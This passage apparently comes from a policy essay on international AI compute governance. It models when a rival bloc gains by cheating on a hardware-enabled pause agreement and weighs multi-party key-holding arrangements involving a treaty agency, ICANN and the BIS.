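A state that holds a key could also gain more by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* models two rival blocs, each of which values a stable agreement at 1 and victory in an AI race at U. If the agreement breaks down, the race ends in catastrophe for both with probability d. If it does not, the bloc that cheated first wins with probability w, and the loser gets nothing. Cheating pays when

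U(1 − d)w > 1.

With U at 1.5 and d at 10%, w would have to be above 74%, which is very unlikely, according to the paper, if the other side can detect cheating quickly. The result is sensitive to U, the value of victory. If U is 2, a w of 56% is enough.

The paper also considers an approver that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips and could then refuse to renew everyone else's permission. Under 3-of-3, a cheating state could do this alone, and its w might be far above 74% because its rivals would have very little compute until they broke their own controls. Under 2-of-3, it would need an accomplice. This is a good reason not to give a government in the race a key under 3-of-3, even though that rule is otherwise better at sustaining a pause.

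The mixed set has no common funder. The United States could still pressure all three holders, but it would need diplomacy for the treaty agency, a court order for ICANN, and its influence among central bankers for the BIS. Three campaigns would take longer than one and be harder to hide. The set is less well balanced between regions, because ICANN is American and the BIS has tended to side with Western governments when they are united. The treaty agency should therefore have its headquarters outside the West, perhaps in Nairobi, and China should have a real part in running it.

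A more serious weakness of the mixed set is that ICANN and the BIS know little about dangerous AI. Both would probably rely on the treaty agency's findings, so if the agency missed a danger or gave in to pressure to keep quiet about it, all three would sign. The 3-of-3 rule would then offer little more protection than a single holder. ICANN and the BIS would therefore each need their own scientific advisers, with direct access to test results from several national institutes. The treaty should also let either of them withhold its signature if a government stops the agency from publishing the agency's findings.

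The overlap in suppliers is easier to fix. If they choose independently, the three might well pick the same leading HSM maker and the same large email service. The treaty could require them to use different suppliers and to tell one another before changing them.
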